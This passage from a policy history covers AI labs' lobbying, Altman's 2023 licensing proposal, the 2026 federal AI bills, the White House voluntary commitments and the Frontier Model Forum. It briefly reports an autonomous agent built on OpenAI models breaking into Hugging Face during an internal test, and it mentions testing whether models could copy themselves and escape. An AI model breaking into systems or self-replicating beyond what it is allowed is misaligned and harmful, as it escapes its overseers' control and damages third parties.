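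Some of what he asked for that week fits the description. He wanted money for NIST, the National AI Research Resource and the new US AI Safety Institute, all of which would have made officials less dependent on what the labs told them. A company that cared only about being the government's main source of information would be unlikely to ask Congress to fund another one.

Anthropic had a clear stake in other requests Clark made, so it wasn't a neutral broker. He wanted clearer rules on fair use and copyright in AI training, which would affect Anthropic because it trains its models on enormous amounts of text. He also warned against trying to write "perfect, intricate regulatory regimes" when the government was starting from almost nothing. That may have been good advice, but a company that didn't want detailed rules soon would have said the same.

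The safety warnings are the hardest part to judge. Clark treated them as advice against the company's interest, but David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*). On this view, the warnings help Anthropic because they lead to rules that burden start-ups more than a large lab.

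Clark has given Sacks's side some support. In March 2026 he said that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic had always seen its spending on safety as a "profit center" (Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*). If customers choose a lab because it seems careful, warning about danger hurts that lab's business less than it hurts its rivals', and the warnings can still be correct. But Clark was asking Congress for more testing in September 2022, before Anthropic had a commercial model or customers to impress. Sacks was also a venture capitalist who opposed the state AI laws that Anthropic was supporting.

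Clark did not always lead with the warnings either. When Senator Cory Booker asked him an open-ended question at the Hill & Valley Forum in May 2024, he answered that the greatest risk was America failing to use AI. He called for tests of whether powerful systems could help someone do serious harm, but thought existing laws could handle most of the rest. He didn't mention the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems, which many of Anthropic's early supporters cared about most. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he told a House committee on competition with China that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without safety.

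That was a smaller change of emphasis than it seems. Clark had already spent several pages of his 2022 testimony on China's progress, because the hearing was about American leadership in computing. He seems to fit his message to the committee that invites him, as nearly all witnesses do.

Clark's argument about trust also has a weakness. A lab that turns up early because it expects officials to trust it later is already being strategic. That motive doesn't make its facts wrong, and officials can check its claims about a model with a university or another lab. It is much harder to notice the subjects a lab never raises, and an official who has come to rely on one helpful company is less likely to look for them.

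### Lobbyists, offices and a chief global affairs officer

While Clark's team was answering everyone, Anthropic was also paying for ordinary lobbying. *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist*, a Politico newsletter item (Oprysko, 2024), reports that the company hired two outside firms, Aquia Group and Tower 19, in January 2023. One of the lobbyists, Stoney Burke, had previously lobbied for Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI, which was getting far more attention, disclosed no federal lobbying until the last quarter of 2023. Clark did not mention the firms in his account of the team's work in March. A spokesperson later described the lobbying much as Clark had described the team's work, as telling policymakers "what we're seeing at the frontier".

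Rachel Appleton joined Anthropic in autumn 2023 and became its first in-house lobbyist on March 19, 2024. Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) shows that she had been a lawyer for the Senate Judiciary Committee, worked on relations with Congress at the Justice Department, and been chief policy officer of the Drug Enforcement Administration. The company described the subject of her lobbying only as "Artificial intelligence policy". Appleton had worked for Democrats, and a later colleague, Mary Croghan, for Republicans. By 2026 Anthropic was spending more on lobbying than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

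Hiring from both parties was harder for senior jobs. Early in 2025 Anthropic hired several former Biden administration staff, which annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration, according to The Information's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* (2025). In June, after months of searching, it nearly gave its top government relations job to a Republican, but then decided to promote Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama White House. Clark said another person would join under Heck as the company's main contact in Washington, but he declined to say which party they came from.

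In September 2025 Clark told reporters that Anthropic planned to double its Washington staff and open an official office there in 2026, because it had outgrown its coworking space (Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025)). The staff there would work on products and on trust and safety as well as policy. By then the company was choosing whom to see, and Clark and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, were about to spend a week visiting members of Congress, including party leaders and committee chairs, to tell them that AI would affect their constituents far more within a year.

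Clark gave up the policy job in March 2026, after more than five years. Heck became head of public policy, reporting to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) that the company was tripling its policy team and opening its permanent office that spring. But Field, writing for The Verge, was told that the team had already tripled in 2025. If both were true, the team would be growing to nine times its size at the start of 2025. More likely, the company gave one figure and the reporters put it in different tenses. Neither reporter gave a headcount, so the team can't be compared with OpenAI's 35.

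Clark moved to a new internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, with about 30 people from three research teams. One team tests how dangerous the company's models could be, another studies how people use them, and the third looks at jobs and the economy. Clark told Field that policy matters such as a California AI safety bill had taken up more of his previous year than he wanted.

The reorganization split up work that Clark's team had once done together, putting most of the teaching in the Institute and most of the advocacy with Heck. Anthropic said the Institute would report "candidly" on what it was learning, while the public policy staff would work on subjects where the company had "defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls and energy costs. The split should make it easier for officials to tell research from lobbying. Google did nearly the opposite that year when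 it moved its responsibility team into global affairs.

The Institute still depends on the company. Clark said Anthropic allocates most of its computing power each week according to "what seems most important", with no fixed share for his researchers. When asked what would happen if they found something embarrassing, he said the founders shared similar values about disclosure and that he and Dario Amodei had agreed on it the week before.

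Anthropic's job advertisements show how the day-to-day work changed. In 2025 Anthropic sought a federal affairs employee to brief a "diverse set" of people trying to understand AI safety and to help senior colleagues with follow-up requests. In 2026 it advertised a more senior post with the same title, *External Affairs, US Federal*, at $265,000 a year. The job was to run advocacy campaigns, build relationships with House Democrats and "align them to Anthropic's policy priorities", with measurable milestones. Candidates needed at least ten years' experience but not deep expertise in each subject. Clark's 2023 team would have struggled to measure its success this way, since much of its work was helping people who could do nothing for the company in return.

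Early in 2026 Anthropic was also hiring outside Washington. Its *Join our team* page listed four jobs dealing with state and local governments, one for each region of the United States. Anthropic also advertised a job in Paris, covering France and southern Europe, for someone who had worked on campaigns to change French policy. Clark had promised to see officials from any country, and the Paris hire would be based near some of them.

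In August 2026 Anthropic appointed its first chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to run policy and government relations worldwide. According to the company's announcement, Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and had worked in three presidential administrations. Anthropic's former general counsel moved that month to a role dealing with foreign governments (Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* (2026)).

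A company spokesperson told Reuters that Anthropic had wanted a consensus builder as global affairs chief (Dastin, in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). The company had reason to want one after a year of disputes with the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. Oren Cass, a conservative policy thinker and a friend of Cuéllar's, expected him to be "open-minded" about the Trump administration's positions.

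Since January, Cuéllar had also been one of the four trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. He gave up that seat in the summer to take the job, so officials who meet him are dealing with someone who recently helped oversee the company and has worked in government for much of his career.

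## Sam Altman in Congress and the proposal to license AI developers

Sam Altman proposed licensing AI developers at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, after four months of meeting legislators in private. The proposal established his reputation in Congress, though Jack Clark came to distrust such licenses.

Altman previewed GPT-4 at the January breakfast, which was off the record. The Aspen Institute organized it, and more than 20 members of Congress came, according to The New York Times. In March, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, met Altman at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Altman told him, as a warning about jobs, that AI could shrink the workweek from five days to one. During the White House visit in early May, Altman also talked with Senator Schumer about ideas for regulation and China's progress in AI.

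Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted the dinner for 60 House members on the evening before the hearing. On a big screen, Altman asked ChatGPT to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) reports that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that a chief executive had put on "a magic show" for the lawmakers who might soon regulate him.

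The breakfast, this dinner and Senator Warner's dinner the next day together had more than 90 guests. Some people may have gone to more than one, but the three meals could still account for most of the "at least 100" members of Congress Altman had met by June. That figure is weak evidence of how many legislators had discussed a law with him.

Legislators received Altman warmly. Congress had threatened the heads of Meta, Amazon and Google with subpoenas to get them to testify, while Altman was, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's words, "willing, able and eager". Fung attributed the reception to OpenAI's calls for regulation and to timing, since the company had not yet had a high-profile mishap. Many legislators also regretted having shielded social media companies from lawsuits in the industry's early years, and AI gave them a chance to handle a new technology differently.

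After the hearing, Altman took a similar message abroad. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) described a planned tour of six continents, but Altman visited 17 cities on four continents. In London, he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he soon retracted the statement.

### What the three witnesses asked for

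Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes claims about AI. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

The clearest statement of Altman's plan came when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript that Tech Policy Press published the same day, Altman listed three:

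1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the license away and would make sure that developers met safety standards.
2. The standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape "into the wild".
3. Independent experts, belonging to neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met them.

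Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and the two agreed that OpenAI would send the senator names of qualified people.

Altman had asked for less in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. Registration is much weaker than licensing, because it only requires a company to tell the government what it is doing, while licensing requires it to get permission first. The written recommendations also did not include a new American agency. Earlier in the hearing, before Altman put an agency at the top of his list, Senator Lindsey Graham had asked whether the simplest approach was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" that could grant and revoke licenses, and Altman replied that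 OpenAI would be enthusiastic. Altman may already have had an agency in mind, since somebody has to issue the licenses.

The plan also would not have applied to OpenAI's existing products. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how a license could cover something as vast as AI, Altman said the license was not for "what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. He also told Senator Josh Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to for six months, so the rule he requested in May 2023 would have placed no burden on the company for some time.

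Marcus proposed a broader safety review before any widespread release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for new medicines, in which the developer has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms. The review would apply above a certain number of users, for example 100 million, so it could have covered products like ChatGPT. He also wanted an agency to monitor systems after release, with the power to recall them, and public money for research on trustworthy AI.

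IBM opposed licensing the technology itself. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI. Under her plan, the law would define the riskiest uses and regulate them most strictly, and companies would tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to carry out impact assessments, including tests for bias, and attest that they had done so. She told Graham she didn't think the country needed a new agency, though she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could be useful. Her approach resembled the EU's draft AI Act, and it suited IBM, which sold AI to businesses and had no consumer chatbot. Hirono pointed out its main difficulty, which is that the same general model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses would require little of the company that made the model.

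### The argument for a license

Altman never set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from his answers and those of Marcus, it goes like this:

1. Some future models will be able to do very serious harm. Altman's examples were a model that could help create new biological agents and one that could manipulate what people believe.
2. Tests can find these abilities before release.
3. Some of the harm would be impossible to undo, so punishing a company afterward would come too late.
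4. Companies competing with each other can't be relied on to test thoroughly or to hold back a model that fails.
5. Few companies can build such models, and all of them need the same scarce chips, so a regulator can find them.
6. Therefore the government should require developers of these models to get its permission, and should be able to withdraw it.

How well licensing works depends heavily on the tests. OpenAI's written testimony said the company "can't anticipate every beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure" before release, and gave this as a reason to release models gradually and learn from how people use them. Clark and Ganguli had made a similar point about unpredictable skills the year before. If tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer still gets a license, and the public may trust the model more because it is licensed. The recall power Marcus proposed would help with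 harms that build up slowly, but not with a model that had already helped someone make a pathogen.

Hawley disputed the need to act in advance. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue the developer in federal court. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Hawley said the threat alone would change how companies behaved. Hawley is probably right about harms such as bad medical advice, where the victim is identifiable and the company can pay. The threat is less useful against a catastrophe that causes damage worth many times what the developer owns, because victims could not collect the full amount. That fits with Altman's wish to require licenses only for the most powerful systems.

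Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, doubted that the regulator would be good enough. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em".

It is also hard to decide which models should need a license. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way was to go by the computing power used in training, but that a better way was to list dangerous capabilities. A regulator can estimate computing power before training starts, but it's a rough guide to danger, and Altman noted that the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. Capabilities are closer to what people worry about, but a developer would have to build and test a model to learn whether it needed a license, which is a problem if the license is also supposed to cover development.

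Altman's off-the-cuff examples of a licensing threshold show how much the wording matters. One was a model that can persuade people or influence their behavior. Read literally, that might have covered GPT-4, which he was telling senators didn't need a license. Earlier in the hearing, he had called the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns.

### Whether licenses protect the companies that ask for them

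Marcus warned the senators that a badly designed agency would "keep out the little players", because only the big ones could bear the burden. Marietje Schaake made much the same objection to Altman's plan in June. The objection doesn't depend on Altman having bad motives, because getting a license takes money and time, and much of that is the same for a small company as for a large one.

If the tests, audits and legal work for one license cost a hypothetical $10 million, they would add 1 percent to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to develop and 50 percent to one that takes $20 million. A large company could also work on its next model while waiting for a license decision, but a start-up with a single product couldn't. The agency would probably have to learn what a good safety test looks like from the labs that already run such tests.

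Altman replied that a high threshold would spare small firms. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google" and the few others in the lead. Start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers, he said, should have room to work. Under such a threshold, the company with the $20 million model in the example would pay nothing.

That answers the objection for the smallest firms, but not for a company whose model costs $100 million and falls just above the threshold. That company would pay 10 percent extra and wait in the same queue as OpenAI. Such companies are the most likely to compete with the leaders, so the threshold protects start-ups that build on OpenAI's models better than start-ups that try to replace those models. When Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the technology, Altman said he saw some benefit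 in it, because a regulator would have fewer companies to watch.

Legislators have since tried to address the middle group by combining several thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced in July 2026, applies only if training a system would cost over $100 million in cloud computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The challenger in the example would be exempt until it had a very successful product. A rich newcomer with a dangerous model and no sales would also be exempt, even though a model's revenue is a poor measure of the harm it can do. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the same month, also combined thresholds, starting with a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)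 shows that it then sorted developers into higher tiers by how much they had spent on AI over three years.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal sets no minimum threshold for regulation. Every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. Jayapal aims partly to break up the large companies, but her plan would also burden small ones far more than anything Altman suggested.

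### From the Insight Forums to a different message

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent oversight body would license AI developers. The framework named GPT-4 as an example of a model it would cover, so the senators went further than Altman had. It also kept Hawley's idea of letting people sue. Congress did not pass the law.

The Senate's attention had moved to Schumer, who wanted his colleagues to learn about AI before they wrote a broad law. He held the first of his AI Insight Forums behind closed doors that month, with guests including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to a New York Times report excerpted by OODA Loop, about a dozen technology leaders attended, from companies worth more than $6.5 trillion together, alongside union leaders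 and civil society groups. Industry had about half of the roughly two dozen seats. Later forums covered narrower subjects and had less famous guests.

Schumer said he was "building a foundation for bipartisan A.I. policy that Congress can pass". After nine forums, he and three other senators published a roadmap in May 2024. It called for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense and left most of the lawmaking to the Senate's committees. It did not propose a licensing agency. The industry's presence at the forums may be part of the reason, but this is hard to tell because the meetings were closed and because Altman, one of the most powerful attendees, had publicly asked for licenses four months before the first forum.

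When Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, he instead called for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*. His written testimony was about chips, energy, data and an American-led version of AI. He had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023, but Goldman noted that he now said little about it.

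Altman's position did change between 2023 and 2025, but the setting of the 2025 hearing made the change look larger than it was. That hearing was about competition with China, and he testified beside the heads of two companies that supply computing power. In 2023 he had been answering questions about rules. Even then, when Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman first mentioned slowing American industry so much that China got ahead. Still, requiring a license before release slows companies by design, so his 2023 and 2025 requests are hard to reconcile. OpenAI had also changed by 2025. Nearly a fifth of its staff worked in sales, and Altman used part of that year's hearing to defend a restructuring meant to help it raise more money.

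All such proposals can be read more cynically. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (April 2026) observed that AI companies can suggest sweeping policies knowing Congress is unlikely to act, "and still claim they warned Washington". Altman couldn't have been sure in 2023 that Congress wouldn't act, since senators from both parties were agreeing with him in public, but he also faced no consequences when nothing happened.

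### The federal bills of late 2026

Licensing came back after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. Two days later Lieu, who had co-hosted the 2023 dinner, introduced the Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its system. It might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it excludes structured testing from its definition of an incident and applies only to systems that companies offer to others.

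By December, several proposals that would let the government stop a dangerous model were before Congress or close to it. None has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman had described, because it would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The table compares these and the other proposals with Altman's 2023 plan.

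| Proposal | Who would check the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan, May 2023 | A new agency and independent auditors | Refuse or revoke a license |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Withhold approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
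| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer) | The National Security Agency, within 30 days plus one extension | Review a model before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | The company, which reports incidents | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| National AI Charter Act framework (Jayapal) | Government testing facilities | Refuse a company a charter or a high-risk system approval |

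Only some of these would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. A license required only at release comes too late to prevent that kind of accident. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally, and would let the regulator require human oversight of AI research. Altman's 2023 plan covered development too, and he told Hawley that models should have to pass safety standards before training. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which is close to what Hawley wanted. Its weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

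The MONITOR Act's resemblance to Altman's plan is not good evidence that he caused it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), published in September, Schiff wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from "experts, companies and researchers" and was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". So the labs did influence his thinking. But he also had the breach and months of warnings from AI workers to respond to, and Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Publicly, though, President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more regulation and backed safety principles that he called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Schiff answered with the fourth step in the argument for licenses,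 that voluntary promises won't last because profit and competition make it hard for any company to hold back alone.

The labs have not united in support of licensing. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that in September, Altman quickly followed Dario Amodei of Anthropic in promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. That step is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a model. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it already was. Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline that included government authority to block unsafe models and a possible waiting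 period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful model to build its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

A federal license could also affect state law, which the companies care about a great deal. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that paired the power to block unsafe models with a ban on stronger state rules, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. A company that accepted a federal license under them could still face a stricter rule in California, so it would be giving up more than under the September draft.

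Any of these bills will probably have to wait for the new Congress in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Some of their incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1. His defeated rival had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer had not said whether he wanted one.

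## The White House commitments of July 2023 and the Frontier Model Forum

Two months after Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for AI, the White House got seven AI companies to promise outside testing of their models without any new law. It called the promises voluntary commitments, meaning that the companies made them to the government in public but faced no legal penalty for breaking them.

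### Bargaining without a law

The talks began on May 4, 2023, when Vice President Harris met with the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. President Biden joined for part of the meeting. No statute let the administration require a company to test a chatbot before releasing it. Officials could offer the companies a public event with the president and an early say in later policy, and could remind them that an executive order might follow.

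It would also have been awkward for companies that had called for licensing to refuse to promise tests. Altman had publicly asked for licenses, and on the day of the announcement Brad Smith of Microsoft again backed a "licensing regime for highly capable models", according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023).

The companies may have helped choose the subjects of the commitments. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials held a second meeting, about cybersecurity threats, because the companies asked for it. Protecting models from theft then became one of the eight commitments. The administration also consulted 20 other governments, and Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July.

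The White House published the final text of the commitments but not the drafts, which makes it hard to tell who wrote what. One clause names Claude 2, which Anthropic released on July 11, so somebody was still editing it in the last ten days before publication. The clause doesn't name Llama 2, which Meta released on July 18, although Meta was a signatory.

Officials haven't filled in the details of the negotiations in their later accounts. Ben Buchanan became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, during the talks. In an interview on Audioboom a year later, he began a list of the year's progress with "the voluntary commitments from 15 leading American companies" but said nothing about the bargaining. Of the 15, Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British.

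### Eight promises and what they left open

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) is the full text of the commitments and is a few pages long. The table restates the promises in plain words.

| Promise | What the companies agreed to do | What the wording left open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers (red-teaming), such as help with weapons or hacking, or a model's ability to copy itself | Which results should stop a release |
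| Sharing information | Set up or join a forum on safety practices, and work with governments "as appropriate" | What to share, and when |
| Protecting weights | Guard the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model | How strong the protection should be |
| Outside reports | Reward people who find flaws | How large the rewards should be, and whether the finders risk a lawsuit |
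| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-made sound and images | A deadline, and anything about text |
| Public reports | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models | Which test results are too dangerous to publish |
| Research on harms | Prioritize work on bias, discrimination and privacy | How much money or work this means |
| Useful AI | Build systems for problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education | Nearly everything |

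The testing promise mattered most, but it had the largest loophole. A company could find that its model gave real help to someone making a pathogen, release it anyway, and still have kept the promise. The text also didn't name the outside experts who would help with the testing. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) describes one concrete plan, a public test of several companies' systems at the DEF CON hacking convention that August.

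The watermarking promise covered only systems that a company introduced after it had developed a watermark, so it would never apply to a company that didn't finish one. The last two promises described work that most of the signatories were already doing.

A separate scope clause further limited the promises that mentioned particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier. Those promises therefore did not cover any product the companies were selling.

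The clause also exempted many future models. If the best model on the market scored 100 on some overall measure of ability, a signatory whose own best model scored 70 could release one that scored 90 and it would not be covered, even though it was a big step for the company and nearly as capable as the leader's. Neither would a model that beat all others at biology but was worse at everything else, because the test was overall power. It is also unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each release. If it meant July 2023, all of the large labs' new models would have come into scope within a year or two, whereas the other reading would only ever cover models more powerful than any before them.

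Eight more companies signed the commitments on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their version covered new models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model, even if other companies had stronger ones. Apple signed in July 2024, after announcing Apple Intelligence, which brought the total to 16.

### Enforcement and its critics

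Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that "we will use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce the commitments, and added that legislation was needed too. The most obvious lever was the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking public promises. That power works well against a specific promise, such as not to sell customers' data, but would be much harder to use against a company that had promised to "work toward" sharing information.

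James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said many technology companies have historically failed to "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, objected that people with a financial stake in AI were leading the conversation. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established firms could shape such arrangements to suit themselves while newcomers had no say.

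Menaldo's objection is weaker for promises than for licenses, because a start-up that didn't sign didn't have to pay for tests or wait for approval. The objection gets stronger if a later law copies the promises, because the signatories would then have helped write rules for everyone else.

The commitments had defenders outside the companies. Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at Berkeley, conceded in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late", and contrasted the United States with the EU, which was about to pass a comprehensive law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules (CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023)).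 The administration agreed, at least on paper, and the companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### Who spoke for each company

For the July announcement, most of the large companies sent the people who dealt with governments, while Anthropic and Inflection sent their chief executives. Amazon sent Adam Selipsky, the head of its cloud business.

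The nature of the promises largely explains why Google sent Kent Walker and Anthropic sent its chief executive, Dario Amodei. At Google, guarding model weights, marking images, paying for bug reports and studying bias were jobs for several departments, and Walker already oversaw several of the teams that would have to carry out the promises or defend the company if it broke them. At Anthropic, Amodei could order a test himself. A large company may also prefer that its chief executive not be the person who made a promise in front of the president.

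OpenAI was starting to have policy executives, rather than its founders, represent it. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, went to the White House for the commitments. When four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later, Anna Makanju, vice president of global affairs, spoke for OpenAI, alongside Kent Walker of Google, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

### One view from four companies

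In the second commitment, each company promised to set up or join a forum, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up their own. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed aims that partly repeated the commitments, including research on safety, best practices, and ways to share information with governments. Makanju told TIME that the companies also set up the forum because policymakers had asked for an industry-wide approach to safety practices and the labs didn't yet have "a common language" for many of the risks.

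A shared body saves time for both labs and officials. Suppose an agency asks four labs how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each written answer takes 40 staff hours, the figure used in the illustrative month for OpenAI's team. Four separate answers take 160 hours. One joint answer takes 80, including ten hours for each lab to check it, and the official has only one document to read. The time saved matters to a company with three or five policy staff.

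Joint answers also give officials less information, because they contain only what every member will accept and don't show what the members argued about. At the May hearing, senators learned a good deal from watching IBM and OpenAI disagree about licenses.

The founders also defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models", and they required members to develop and deploy such models. Under a literal reading, no company could qualify for long, because a model becomes one of the existing models once it is released. The Forum later asked instead for evidence that a company had the expertise and resources to build or deploy frontier models at scale. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

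Fortune described the Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby" (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*). Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard and wrote a book on lobbying, told the magazine that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but still use it, because regulators outside a company will always know less about a model than the people who built it. He thought policymakers were responsible for keeping the Forum's influence from becoming undue, since they make the rules.

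The Forum's record looks more like a technical association's than a lobbying firm's, but policy staff from its member companies hold most of its board seats. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members. Those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all had policy or global affairs in their titles, and Microsoft's was its chief responsible AI officer. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages $500,000 for each of the six member companies, about the combined salaries of two of the congressional leads OpenAI was advertising for.

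More money went through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million program funded by the four founders and several philanthropies. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Regulators and academics can use the test as well as the labs, which makes officials a little less dependent on the companies that helped pay for it.

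### The executive order and its repeal

Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned parts of two of the July commitments into legal duties. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and hand over their red-teaming results. The first FRONTIER Act, in 2026, started from the same computing threshold.

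These duties were also limited. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4 was at about a fifth of the threshold, so the order, like the scope clause, was aimed at models that didn't exist yet. A company had to report a bad test result but could still release the model. For the other promises, the order mostly gave work to agencies, directing NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming and the Commerce Department to produce guidance on marking AI content.

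President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Nobody revoked the commitments, and the federal regulations meant to replace them never came. The commitments don't specify whose regulations would end them, so a company could argue that European or Californian rules already have.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

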